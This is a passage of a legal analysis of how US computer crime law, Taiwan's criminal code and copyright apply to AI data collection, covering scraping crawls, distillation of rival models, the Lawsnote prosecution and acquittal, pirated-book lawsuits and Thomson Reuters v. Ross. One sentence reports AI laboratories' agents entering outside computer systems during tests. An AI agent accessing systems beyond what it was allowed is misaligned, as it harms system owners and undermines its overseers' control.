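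| Chatbot that fetches a page to answer a question | As above | The AI company's | Unsettled, but probably the AI company |
| Bulk crawl for training data | The developer | The developer's | The developer |
| Crawl by a hired company | Usually the developer, through its instructions | The hired company's | The hired company, though the developer may share liability |
| Crawl through a program on other people's computers | The developer | Those people's | Unsettled, but probably the developer |

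A chatbot that fetches a page looks like Comet to its user, who in both cases asks a question and has a program find the answer. But the chatbot's requests normally come from the AI company's own servers, so the company cannot rely on the fact that protected Perplexity, which was that Comet's requests came from the user's computer. JOLT Digest, published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, notes that agents are increasingly moving from the user's machine to the provider's servers and virtual computers. If the location of the sending computer decides the case, an agent's access could become trespass because its maker moved the same software to a data centre.

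The AI company would have an argument from copyright law. Goldman compares Comet with Cablevision, which let customers record television programmes on equipment it ran. A court held that the customer made each recording by pressing the button, although the copy was stored on Cablevision's machines. A judge who applied that reasoning might treat the person who asked the question as the one visiting the website, but an AI company that chose the pages itself could not expect the same treatment.

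Under hiQ, nobody needs authorization to read open pages, so in the western states it hardly matters whether the user or the company read them. The distinction matters for pages behind a login, and in the rest of the country, where hiQ is not binding.

No outside user directs a bulk crawl. The engineer who starts the motorcycle forum crawl works for the developer, which counts as a "whoever" because it is a company, and the requests come from computers that the developer runs or rents. The developer also could not call the crawler an independent visitor, because the Ninth Circuit treated even a much more capable program as a tool. The developer has therefore accessed the forum's computers in all four example crawls and needs a defence based on authorization. The August ruling leaves the earlier analysis of those crawls unchanged.

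Hiring another company to collect the data does not remove the problem. The hired company's servers contact the site, and because the company, unlike the Assistant, is a legal person, it accesses the site itself. It cannot easily call the developer its "user", because it does the collecting. The developer might still answer for the access it ordered. The Ryanair jury found Booking.com responsible for what a partner had done, although the judge later overturned the verdict because of the loss requirement. The CFAA also punishes conspiracy.

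An older case combined these arrangements. In 2007 Ticketmaster sued RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the August ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. The two cases can be reconciled if relaying the requests made RMG a participant in the visits, but courts would then have to examine how each product works, which is slow and expensive.

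A developer might also collect pages through its users' browsers. If 2,000 forum members each opened 50 different threads in a browser that sent screenshots to the developer, it would receive all 100,000 pages without contacting the forum. If the members opened the threads for their own reasons, the developer would probably not have accessed the forum's computers under the August ruling and the BrandTotal decision, even if the threads were behind a login. It could still face privacy claims from the members and copyright claims over the posts.

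The protection would probably end if the developer chose the pages. Some proxy networks relay requests through ordinary people's devices, often because the owners installed an app that allows it. A developer that used 2,000 such devices to copy the forum could say that none of its own machines had contacted the site. But the owners would not know what they were fetching, so they could hardly be called the visitors. Amazon's argument about control is most persuasive here, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule it out.

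Reports in July 2026 described AI laboratories' agents entering outside computer systems during tests. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that such an agent is the laboratory's tool. But the CFAA punishes only intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person meant to enter the system, and perhaps nobody at the laboratory chose it.

### When the source is another company's model

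A developer can also collect training data from a competitor's AI model. It sends the model many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to respond similarly, a process called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when the original model belongs to a rival whose terms of service forbid customers to use the model's answers to build competing products.

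A rival's model computes each answer on request for someone with an account or access key, rather than publishing pages for a crawler to copy. Collecting its answers therefore clearly involves the rival's computers, and a login protects them. Copyright offers the model's owner little help, because the United States generally does not protect text that a machine writes without a human author. Section 1201 does not help either, because it covers only copyrighted works. Google could not use it to protect results pages that contained nothing copyrighted.

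OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had distilled its models. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people linked to DeepSeek had accessed its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are allegations by competitors. Such collection is hard to detect because, by Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which one busy customer could produce.

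Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that AI companies can do much to enforce such terms. They argue that a customer with lawful access to a model does not commit an offence under the CFAA by using its answers in a way the terms forbid. *Van Buren* supports this argument, since the police sergeant in that case had a worse purpose and still committed no offence under the statute. The customer's account allows it to put questions to the model and receive answers, and later training on those answers is a matter of use rather than access.

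The argument is convincing for a company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and quietly saves the answers. This is the same situation as crawl D, except that the data comes from a model instead of a forum. The company breaks a promise, and the owner can sue for breach of contract if it can show damage and persuade the court that copyright law does not override the claim. An engineer at that company has little reason to fear prosecution under the CFAA.

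People can also get a model's answers without dealing with its owner. In 2023 researchers trained a model called Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had held for their own purposes and then posted on the site ShareGPT. Whatever OpenAI's terms said about the answers, the researchers did not need to access OpenAI's computers to get them.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and it alleges that the laboratories were therefore never eligible for accounts and got them by deception. Henderson and Lemley's argument assumes lawful access, which Anthropic would say the laboratories never had. The laboratories could answer, as the operator of a fake LinkedIn profile might, that the lie only broke a contractual rule. This answer would be harder to maintain because Anthropic excluded the whole country rather than just restricting how customers behaved. A court that accepted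 only technical limits as gates would ask how Anthropic enforced the exclusion and whether the laboratories disguised their location to get past it.

Closing an account would further strengthen the owner's case. If Anthropic told a laboratory in writing that it was not welcome, and the laboratory returned under another name, Power Ventures would apply almost directly. The August ruling would not help the laboratory, because its staff or its hired resellers sent the prompts and no outside customer had asked for the answers. A reseller would count as a hired company, and the main issue would become whether the laboratory knew about the false accounts.

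A civil claim would still have to meet the loss requirement. The owner could count the cost of finding the accounts and shutting them down, if a court accepted that as a technological harm. It could not count the competitive value of what the rival learned, which is its main concern. Prosecutors do not need to prove loss. The Justice Department's 2022 policy would discourage a charge based only on a false name, but not one against a laboratory that Anthropic had told in writing to stay out. The practical obstacle to prosecution is that the suspects live in China, where US authorities cannot arrest them. A domestic rival that used the same methods would be much easier to prosecute.

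## 2021 to December 2026: Taiwan's Lawsnote case, from conviction to acquittal

Taiwanese prosecutors brought criminal charges over a dispute between two domestic competitors. Lawbank runs a long-established database of Taiwanese laws, and the start-up Lawsnote used crawlers to copy much of it. In June 2025 a court sentenced Lawsnote's two founders to prison, and on December 3, 2026 an appeal court acquitted them. Both courts thought the founders had no right to take the data as they did. They disagreed about whether the copying had damaged anyone, which Taiwan's Criminal Code requires for the offence, and about whether copyright protected any of the records.

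### Articles 358 and 359 of the Criminal Code

Article 358 covers intrusion. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院) explained in January 2025 that the offender must get into somebody else's computer without justification by entering that person's account name and password, breaking a protective measure or exploiting a flaw in the system.

Article 359 punishes anyone who, without justification, obtains, deletes or alters the electromagnetic records (data stored on a computer) of another person's computer and so causes damage to the public or another person. It does not require an intrusion. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of NT$600,000, about US$20,000. Every crawler obtains records from other people's computers, so whether scraping is a crime depends on whether it lacked justification and caused damage.

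Taiwan's Supreme Court has read both "without justification" and "damage" broadly. In a 2021 case, it held that a person acts without justification if he has no proper reason, lacks the owner's permission, has no right to dispose of the records, acts against the owner's will or exceeds his authorization. In a 2023 case, it held that damage includes undermining the holder's exclusive control or full use of the records in a way that harms the holder's interests, even if no financial loss has yet occurred. Unlike loss under the CFAA, damage in Taiwan is part of the crime itself, but the law sets no minimum amount.

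The victim also has to complain to the authorities within six months of learning who the offender is, so Taiwanese prosecutors cannot pursue a scraper under these articles if the website's owner chooses not to complain.

### How Lawsnote built its database

Guo, a lawyer, and Hsieh, an engineer, founded Lawsnote in March 2016. It offers a legal search service with a free version and a professional version that cost NT$666 a month. In 2018 and 2019 Hsieh wrote six crawlers and copied 331,524 records from Lawbank's website. The records were 102,520 texts of laws and regulations, 130,936 attachments and 98,068 legislative histories. A legislative history lists the dates when a law was passed, amended or renamed, with the numbers of the official documents.

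Taiwanese laws are public documents published on government websites. Hsieh told prosecutors that he used Lawbank because crawling one site was faster, and because government sites did not always keep earlier versions. Lawbank's collection was also larger, with more than 88,000 laws and rules in October 2021, compared with about 13,000 in the government's national database. Lawbank had obtained some older texts, including a diplomatic exchange about the former British concession in Xiamen, by buying books from second-hand stalls and typing out the texts.

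Hsieh also said he had asked Guo whether they could crawl a competitor's website. Guo answered that the content was government information and remained public property even on a private website.

Early in 2021 the manager of Lawbank's data department searched Lawsnote for obscure administrative rules and recognised her own department's wording. Lawbank had written a short explanatory note for a school's staffing table and labelled the note as its own. Lawsnote had the same note under the label "remarks". Lawsnote's pages also changed when Lawbank's did, before the government's pages had been updated.

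Lawbank complained to the police on April 26, 2021. The defence argued that the complaint missed the six-month deadline, because Lawbank had posted a public notice in June 2019 about an unnamed business copying its data in bulk. A Lawbank representative testified that the company had seen unusual traffic from university libraries at the time and had suspected a university. The judges accepted this testimony and held that the six months began only when Lawbank was sure who was responsible.

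*從判賠1億到全部無罪！Lawsnote纏訟5年大逆轉，為何法院認定「爬蟲未造成實質損害」？* (李, 2026) reports that more than ten police officers searched Lawsnote's new office on August 4, 2021. A year later, Guo learned from the news that prosecutors had indicted him.

### The conviction of June 2025

On June 24, 2025 the New Taipei District Court (臺灣新北地方法院) sentenced Guo to four years in prison and Hsieh to two. It fined the company NT$1.5 million and ordered the two men to forfeit about NT$8.3 million in proceeds of crime. The judges found them guilty of violating article 359 by taking all 331,524 records, and of criminal copyright infringement by copying the legislative histories. The formal sentence names only the copyright offence. However, the judges accepted that nobody owned copyright in the law texts and attachments, about 70% of the records, so article 359 was the only basis for treating the copying of those records as a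 crime.

The defence said that Lawbank had no login or other barrier in front of the legislative histories, and that visitors could look them up for free, as often as they liked. The court found the copying unjustified mainly because of Lawbank's terms of use. Since January 2017, these had allowed visitors to read pages in a browser or print them, but not to copy the data to a disk or load it into another database without written consent. The defence replied that Lawbank had banned automated programs only in November 2020, after the crawling. The judges thought this made no difference, because the founders had copied the data into a competing product without permission, which would have broken the terms even if done by hand.

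This conclusion follows easily from the Supreme Court's definition, since a person who breaks the terms exceeds the authorization he was given. The problem is the definition, which raises the concern behind Van Buren and Recital 17 of the EU directive that whoever writes the terms decides what is a crime. The judges also had to show that the founders knew the terms. They relied partly on Guo's Lawbank membership, but he registered on October 8, 2019, near the end of the period in which Hsieh ran the crawlers, so his registration is weak evidence of what he knew in 2018.

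The court found damage because Lawsnote had spent nothing on compiling the records and could therefore charge less, so Lawbank might lose business. Applying the Supreme Court's 2023 test, the judges held that this possibility was enough. On this reasoning, almost any copying of a competitor's database would cause damage, and the damage requirement in article 359 would exclude few such cases.

The copyright conviction depended on whether Lawbank had shown creativity in selecting and arranging the information in its histories. The judges compared them with the government's versions. Lawbank listed the newest change first, wrote dates in Chinese numerals, and gave the numbers of the amended articles, the date each change took effect, and the old and new names of any renamed law. The court considered this more than enough, and quoted the US Supreme Court's statement in the Feist case that the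 required level of creativity is extremely low. But the US court denied copyright to the telephone directory in that case, because listing names alphabetically fell below even that level.

The judges rejected the fair use defence, citing Thomson Reuters v. Ross, a US ruling of February 2025 against a company that had trained an AI tool on another company's legal data. They concluded that nobody may use AI training as an excuse to escape the law. They considered Lawsnote's conduct more serious than training because Lawsnote had put the copied records directly into a competing product.

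The remark concerned copyright and was not necessary to the decision, since Lawsnote had not trained a model on the records. Still, it suggested how the same judges might treat an AI developer. Article 359 has no fair use defence, and a developer that broke a site's terms to collect training data would have exceeded its authorization in the same way. In *Does Using Crawlers to Download Content from a Law Database Infringe Copyright?*, the law firm Lee and Li described the courts as extending the protection of legal databases to the Criminal Code.

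### The award of NT$105 million

Taiwanese law lets the victim of a crime claim compensation within the criminal case. In a separate judgment, the New Taipei District Court ordered the company and both founders to pay Lawbank NT$105,451,644, roughly US$3.5 million, plus interest. The court adopted Lawbank's estimate of what the records had cost to compile. Lawbank had calculated it by multiplying the number of items by the time one item took and by a monthly labour cost of NT$114,991.

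| Records | Items counted | Minutes for each | Cost (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law texts | 102,520 | 30 | 33,480,412 |
| Attachments | 130,936 | 22 | 31,317,440 |
| Legislative histories | 535,665 entries | 7 | 40,653,792 |

The judges reasoned that if Lawsnote had bought the records at cost price, Lawbank would have received this sum. Lawsnote had paid nothing, so they treated the sum as Lawbank's lost profit. This is hard to accept, because Lawbank could still sell access to its records, and a company that sells access to many customers does not expect any one of them to pay the whole cost of building the database. The sum is a better measure of what Lawsnote saved.

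About NT$65 million of the award, or 61%, was for law texts and attachments that copyright did not protect. Lawbank could recover that part because the judges treated its control over the electromagnetic records as a legal interest that the founders had violated. Computer crime law therefore accounted for more of the award than copyright did.

Lawbank had asked for three times as much under the Fair Trade Act, Taiwan's competition law, which allows triple damages for intentional conduct. The court refused because a victim can claim damages in a criminal case only for the crimes charged, and the indictment did not mention unfair competition. Lawbank could bring that claim separately.

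### The property database ruling

The founders appealed to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, which had considered the same two articles in a case about addresses five months before their conviction.

Taiwan's postal service could not match addresses to apartment complexes. The head of a software company that worked for the postal service found the information on a property website. According to the Taipei District Court (臺灣臺北地方法院), prosecutors accused him of writing a crawler and copying addresses and the names of the matching complexes over about a week in March 2022. They charged him and his company with copyright infringement, and the court acquitted both in March 2024.

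On appeal the prosecutors argued that he had also violated articles 358 and 359. On January 16, 2025, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court rejected both arguments. The crawler imitated a person using a browser, and there was no evidence that the man had entered the website owner's password or broken any protection, so article 358 did not apply. Article 359 did not apply either, because the site let anyone search and read all its building data for free, and the judges therefore found it hard to say that he had obtained the data without justification.

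The judges also upheld the acquittal on copyright. The owner had combined government records and property listings, mostly with a patented program. They held that no amount of effort or expense creates copyright if the selection and arrangement show no creativity.

Lawbank also let visitors read its records for free, yet the New Taipei judges convicted the defendants. The most likely explanation for the difference is the terms of use. The judges in the property case mentioned no terms, so the only evidence of the owner's wishes was that the website was open to everyone.

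### The acquittal of December 3, 2026

The appeal court overturned the convictions of Guo, Hsieh and the company and cancelled the award. According to 李, the judges distinguished taking data improperly from committing a crime.

They agreed with the New Taipei court that the taking was without justification, because copying on this scale went beyond what Lawbank allowed. The property ruling therefore does not protect everyone who scrapes an open site, since a crawler can still meet the first condition of article 359 if the owner's terms restrict copying.

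The founders won on the second condition for two reasons. First, the records contained legal information that the law requires to be public, and Lawbank's spending on the records did not give it a right to exclude others. Second, there was no evidence that the crawlers had overloaded the server, interrupted the service, deleted or altered data, or affected ordinary searches.

The first reason mainly helps people who copy laws and similar official material, while the second would help anyone whose crawler puts little load on a site's servers, whatever it copies. The second also resembles the emphasis on technological harm in Van Buren, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 test from Taiwan's Supreme Court, under which interference with control of the records can be damage even if every computer works normally.

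The first reason fits that test better, since Lawbank could hardly have exclusive control of public laws that it showed to everyone. Lawbank's best reply is that its staff had typed out some of the texts from old books. Many of these were not on any government site, so in practice Lawbank controlled the only convenient digital copy. The appeal judges still had the stronger position, since the difficulty of finding a law did not give Lawbank ownership of it.

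The copyright ruling followed the approach of the property case. A legislative history records the issuing agency, the date, the document number and the articles affected. The judges held that legal facts and searchers' needs determined this content, so the arrangement was functional and lacked the creativity that copyright requires. Writing dates in Chinese numerals or listing the newest change first is a very small choice, although the New Taipei judges were right that different editors write histories differently. Protecting such choices would have let Lawbank stop others from copying the facts along with the format.

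The appeal judges did not approve of Lawsnote's conduct. They left open whether a company that saves costs by crawling a competitor's site, and then competes with it, violates article 25 of the Fair Trade Act, which forbids clearly unfair conduct that could affect the market. Lawbank has a reasonable case, because the Fair Trade Commission's guidelines include a similar example, in which a business copies website data that another has worked hard to compile and presents it as its own. But the judges held that this was a question for a civil lawsuit, and that a breach of competition law would not by itself prove a crime. South Korean courts had also treated the civil and criminal questions separately in the Yanolja case.

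Prosecutors may still appeal. Lawbank can appeal against the loss of its award only if they do.

### What the prosecution cost Lawsnote

Guo described the costs in a Facebook post that 李 summarises. He has an interest in stressing them, but the largest follows from the court's orders. The New Taipei judges allowed Lawbank to collect the NT$105 million before any appeal if it deposited about NT$35 million as security. Lawsnote could prevent this only by depositing the whole sum. Guo wrote that the company would otherwise have failed, and that within a month it raised the deposit and a year's operating costs. His family mortgaged a home, friends contributed and two banks agreed to help.

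The conviction also damaged the company's reputation. Investors and business partners stopped talks, customers about to sign contracts postponed them, and people invited to join Lawsnote's board declined. A Japanese bank indefinitely postponed opening an account for the company. A government start-up centre asked it to leave for the time being, and financial-industry clients began audits and took the matter to their boards.

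Lawsnote survived the case. Guo wrote that it kept all its existing customers, and during the case it set up a Japanese subsidiary and launched an AI product. It can now recover the deposit in full. But the case had lasted more than five years since the search, and a start-up whose founders could not raise NT$105 million in a month would probably have closed before the appeal court ruled. An acquittal is therefore limited comfort to a small developer deciding whether to crawl a competitor's site.

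### The four crawls in Taiwan

For crawls of the motorcycle forum, the two articles would probably apply as follows.

| Crawl | Article 358: intrusion | Article 359: without justification | Article 359: damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open pages, no objection | No | No | Unlikely |
| B: open pages after a letter | No | Yes | Unlikely if the crawler runs slowly |
| C: evading address blocks and CAPTCHAs | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
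| D: account whose terms forbid scraping | No | Yes | Arguable |

Crawl A is close to the property case. The answer would change if the forum had posted terms like Lawbank's, because the developer, like Lawsnote, would then depend on the damage condition. Even a robots.txt file might be enough if the developer knew about it, since it shows the crawler acted against the owner's will.

In crawl B, the forum's letter makes clear that the developer had no justification. The developer could not argue, as Lawsnote did, that it had copied public laws, because private individuals wrote the threads. It would rely on the other reason for Lawsnote's acquittal and show that one request per second had not slowed the server. A prosecutor could answer, using the New Taipei court's reasoning, that if the developer's model answers questions about motorcycle repairs, people may stop visiting the forum and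 it may lose advertising. The appeal court would probably treat that as a matter for competition law, but the Supreme Court has not yet said whether it agrees.

Crawl C carries the most legal risk because article 358 does not require damage, so the argument that got Lawsnote's founders acquitted would not help. Disguising the crawler as a browser is not an intrusion under the property ruling, and switching IP addresses looks more like avoiding a barrier than breaking one. A CAPTCHA is more clearly a protective measure, and software that solves it arguably breaks it. The developer would again reply that any human visitor can read the threads.

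Prosecutors have brought a case somewhat similar to crawl D. They alleged that a man had exploited a loophole in the membership system of LiTV, a video streaming site. His program collected playlist files around the clock without playing the videos. These files show where the pieces of each video are stored. The prosecutors argued that staff had to spend time checking the system's security. In October 2024 the same appeal court, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院), upheld his acquittal.

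In crawl D the developer uses its own account, so it does not enter anyone else's password, and article 358 does not apply. But it breaks terms that it accepted, which meets the first condition of article 359. Its defence would therefore depend almost entirely on what counts as damage, the second condition, and that is harder to predict than in crawl B. Only members can read the threads, so the forum has kept more control over them than Lawbank had over its laws, and copying them comes closer to the kind of damage the Supreme Court described in 2023.

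## What AI developers' conduct shows about criminal exposure and copyright

Taiwanese prosecutors nearly put Lawsnote out of business over a copied database. The companies that train large AI models copy far more, and the risk of prosecution might influence what they collect. Copyright might too, because it lets authors and publishers sue over the copying itself. The two risks would affect companies' conduct differently, and lawsuits, company policies and experiments now provide some evidence for comparing them.

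### Two kinds of legal pressure

In the United States, a developer that collects data from other people's websites faces these risks under the two laws.

| | CFAA | Copyright law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Prosecutors, and a computer's owner that lost at least $5,000 | The copyright owner, and prosecutors if the infringement was wilful |
| Against whom | Whoever accessed the computer, and sometimes whoever directed the access | Anyone who copies the work |
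| Main defences | The pages were open, or the owner allowed access | Fair use, or a licence |
| Money in a civil case | Usually economic losses only | Actual losses and the infringer's profits, or normally $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if wilful |
| Maximum prison term, first offence | One year, or five if done for commercial advantage or financial gain | One year, or five for commercial copying of at least ten copies worth over $2,500 in 180 days |

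Copyright owners can choose fixed sums, called statutory damages, instead of their actual losses and the infringer's profits. The choice matters because actual losses can be hard to prove. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a designer who asked for a $2.5 million licence fee after the clothing chain Gap used his eyewear in an advertisement. The court found that his evidence supported a fee of $50. Profits are also hard to prove, since one book or article contributes almost nothing to a model trained on millions of them. Statutory damages avoid both problems, and they grow with the number of works. A developer that infringed copyright in 100,000 registered works would normally owe at least $75 million. A website owner that sued over the same crawl under the CFAA could recover only its own costs, however many pages the crawler took.

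A copyright owner can normally get statutory damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began, which publishers often do for books but members of a motorcycle forum do not do for their posts.

Developers can also reduce their risk under computer crime law more easily than their copyright risk. After hiQ, a company that scrapes only publicly accessible pages in the western states faces little risk under the CFAA. Copyright law has no rule that simple, because almost every page a crawler stores contains protected writing and courts decide fair use case by case. A company could therefore take both laws equally seriously and still spend most of its legal budget on copyright.

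Copyright infringement can itself be a crime. The offence that best fits an AI company is wilful infringement for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A company that downloads thousands of pirated books to build a product it sells would seem to meet the purpose and quantity requirements. Proving wilfulness would be harder, because most US courts take it to mean that the defendant knew the copying was illegal. An engineer who honestly believed the copying was fair use would have a defence. The CFAA, by contrast, has no fair use exception, and an honest belief that a model will benefit society does not authorise access to pages behind a login.

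### Whether liability follows the data

According to Lee and colleagues, trespass law and the CFAA typically apply only to the party that scrapes the data, and not to a company that later obtains it and trains a model on it. They write, "Only copyright runs with the data itself". A company that trains on a protected work makes its own copies, so it needs its own copyright defence even if someone else collected the work.

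Suppose the developer that ran crawl C, evading the forum's blocks and CAPTCHAs, sells the 100,000 threads to a second company that has never contacted the forum. Under US law, the second company has probably not accessed the forum's computers or circumvented anything, but it copies the members' posts when it trains on them.

The US cases mostly support this argument. Judge Chhabria dismissed the authors' hacking claim against Meta over pirated books, but their copyright claims continued. A company that takes part in the access is at greater legal risk. A New York judge let Reddit sue Perplexity over searches it had allegedly run through SerpApi's tool.

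Outside the United States, liability is not always limited to whoever took the data. French and German criminal law can apply to people who receive data that somebody else took illegally. EU data protection law applies to every company that stores or uses information about people, wherever the company got it.

Copyright does not protect facts, and in the United States it generally does not protect text that a machine wrote. Even when text is protected, enforcing the copyright may not be worthwhile. The motorcycle forum's members could object to the second company's copying, but a lawsuit over a few unregistered posts would cost far more than they could recover. The second company might be fairly safe under both computer crime law and copyright law.

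Many developers train on Common Crawl's archive, but that does not show that they fear computer crime law more than copyright. A developer with that fear would have a reason to let other people do its crawling. Developers with no legal worries would use the archive too, because it is free and saves them the work of crawling billions of pages.

### What each explanation predicts

If fear of computer crime law mainly determines what developers collect, we would expect them to avoid material behind logins and blocks, whether or not it is copyrighted. If copyright matters more, we would expect them to license or buy works, delete pirated copies and honour opt-outs. These predictions differ most for material that only one of the laws protects.

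| Material | If computer crime law matters more | If copyright matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted pages open to everyone | Take them | License them, or at least honour opt-outs |
| Pirated books on a site open to everyone | Take them | Avoid them, or delete them |
| Copyrighted pages behind a login | Avoid them | License them |
| Uncopyrighted data behind a login, such as a rival model's answers | Avoid it | Take it |

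A developer's decision not to scrape a newspaper's subscriber pages provides little evidence of which law influenced it, because computer crime law and copyright law are both reasons to stay out. The cases involving pirated books and a rival model's answers provide more evidence.

The evidence about the use of the rival's answers consists mainly of accusations. If Anthropic's allegations against three Chinese laboratories are true, computer crime law did not deter the laboratories, but US prosecutors could not easily have reached them. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a company in California would behave.

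### Pirated books

Pirate libraries are websites that let anyone download books without permission from the publishers. They usually require no password, so a company that uses them does not break into anything.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from such sites. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had also heard X's case against Bright Data, ruled that training the Claude models on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a "central library", which Anthropic would not necessarily use for training, infringed copyright. According to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), damages at a trial planned for December 2025 could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

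Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books is the largest known in a US copyright case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, rejecting objections that the sum was too small. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The payment per book is four times the normal statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

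According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully, but the company later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". It spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup held was also fair use. Anthropic kept the pirated files and agreed to destroy them only as part of the settlement.

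The purchases are strong evidence for the copyright explanation, because computer crime law gave Anthropic no reason to pay for books it could download from an open site. But copyright did not stop the earlier downloads, even though the law on copying whole books was well known. It appears to have influenced Anthropic only gradually, and it cost the company a large sum only once a court had ruled and a trial was approaching.

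The lawsuit by Richard Kadrey and other authors against Meta provides more direct evidence, because the court made employees' messages public in early 2025. According to the plaintiffs' filings, Meta collected more than 80 terabytes of data from pirate libraries using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download files normally also upload them to others. One engineer wrote that doing this from a company laptop "doesn't feel right" and warned that sharing the files might be unlawful. According to an internal memo, the team got approval to use the pirate library LibGen after somebody referred the question to "MZ", whom the plaintiffs identify as Mark Zuckerberg. Employees also worried that news coverage would weaken Meta's position with regulators.

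Meta had considered licences, which some employees found slow and expensive. One manager warned that licensing even a single book would make it harder to rely on fair use, so in this instance copyright gave the company a reason not to pay. The concern makes legal sense, because courts consider whether the copying harms the market for the work, and a company that pays for training licences helps to prove that a market for such licences exists. Lee and colleagues suggest that copyright owners may use the same logic, signing licences with some AI companies partly to establish a price for claims against others.

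In June 2025 Judge Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, mainly because they had not produced evidence of harm to the market. He warned that other authors with better evidence might win, and he left open the claim that Meta had distributed books by uploading them.

The messages show that employees worried about copyright and publicity and knew they were taking risks, but not that the law prevented the downloads.

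### Licences and Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Many AI companies now pay for data, which seems to support the copyright explanation, though they get more than permission to copy in return. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes a deal in which the news site Axios gives OpenAI stories and training data, and OpenAI supplies technology and helps fund local newsrooms. Axios owns the copyright in its journalism, so the deal protects OpenAI against a copyright claim, and it also gives OpenAI a partner that uses its products.

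Google's 2024 agreement with Reddit is different because Reddit does not own its users' posts. Reddit could not sell Google an owner's permission to copy them, but it could offer reliable access through an official interface and a way to avoid a dispute with the company that controls the servers. The deal is therefore better evidence that Google valued access than that it feared copyright claims. It does not show that Google feared prosecution, since a steady supply of well-organised data is worth paying for even if scraping is lawful.

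Some developers cannot get a licence for the data they want. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments. Levi, Feirman and colleagues (2025), in *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, note that it first sought a licence for the content of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

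Ross instead hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers framed the questions using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. The best passages were usually those Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

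Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement and interference with contract, but not under hacking law, although the copied material came from a commercial database. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left most of the questions to a jury. In February 2025, Bibas (2025) openly changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters, finding that 2,243 headnotes had been copied into the memos and that this was not fair use.

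The Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' copyright win over Ross Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's headnotes for a highly similar purpose. It advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

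Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to threaten chatbot developers. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect a sentence when its idea can be expressed in very few ways. The criticism has some force because headnotes often follow the judge's own language. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Ross's product returned existing passages and did not write new text.

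The court's concern about competition could still apply to a chatbot. A model trained on a legal database to answer lawyers' questions would compete with that database even if it wrote every answer itself. The comparison with Ross is weaker for a general-purpose model trained on novels, because its purpose is less similar to theirs.

The Ross case also bears on the argument that copyright follows the data. Ross lost even though LegalEase and a subcontractor did the copying. But Ross did not dispute on appeal that their acts counted as its own, so the court did not have to decide whether a developer is liable for copying by a supplier it did not direct. Even if a court ruled that it is not, Lee and colleagues' argument would still hold, because the developer makes another copy when it trains on the supplier's data.

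The ruling cannot explain what developers did before September 2026. It gives them a reason to seek licences from companies whose products they plan to compete with, but those companies have the least reason to grant them.

### Published crawler rules and the EU code of practice

Developers' published promises are the best evidence that computer crime law influences how they scrape. Anthropic says that its crawler does not open pages that require a password or login and does not bypass CAPTCHAs. When OpenAI introduced GPTBot in 2023, it said that it would filter out sources behind a paywall. These promises apply whether or not copyright protects the pages, as we would expect if developers were trying to avoid criminal liability for unauthorized access.

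Copyright law also gives companies reasons to stay outside logins and other barriers. Section 1201 of the DMCA makes it legally risky to bypass a CAPTCHA that protects copyrighted writing, and the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining require lawful access. A company that promises to stay outside logins may be responding to copyright law rather than computer crime law.

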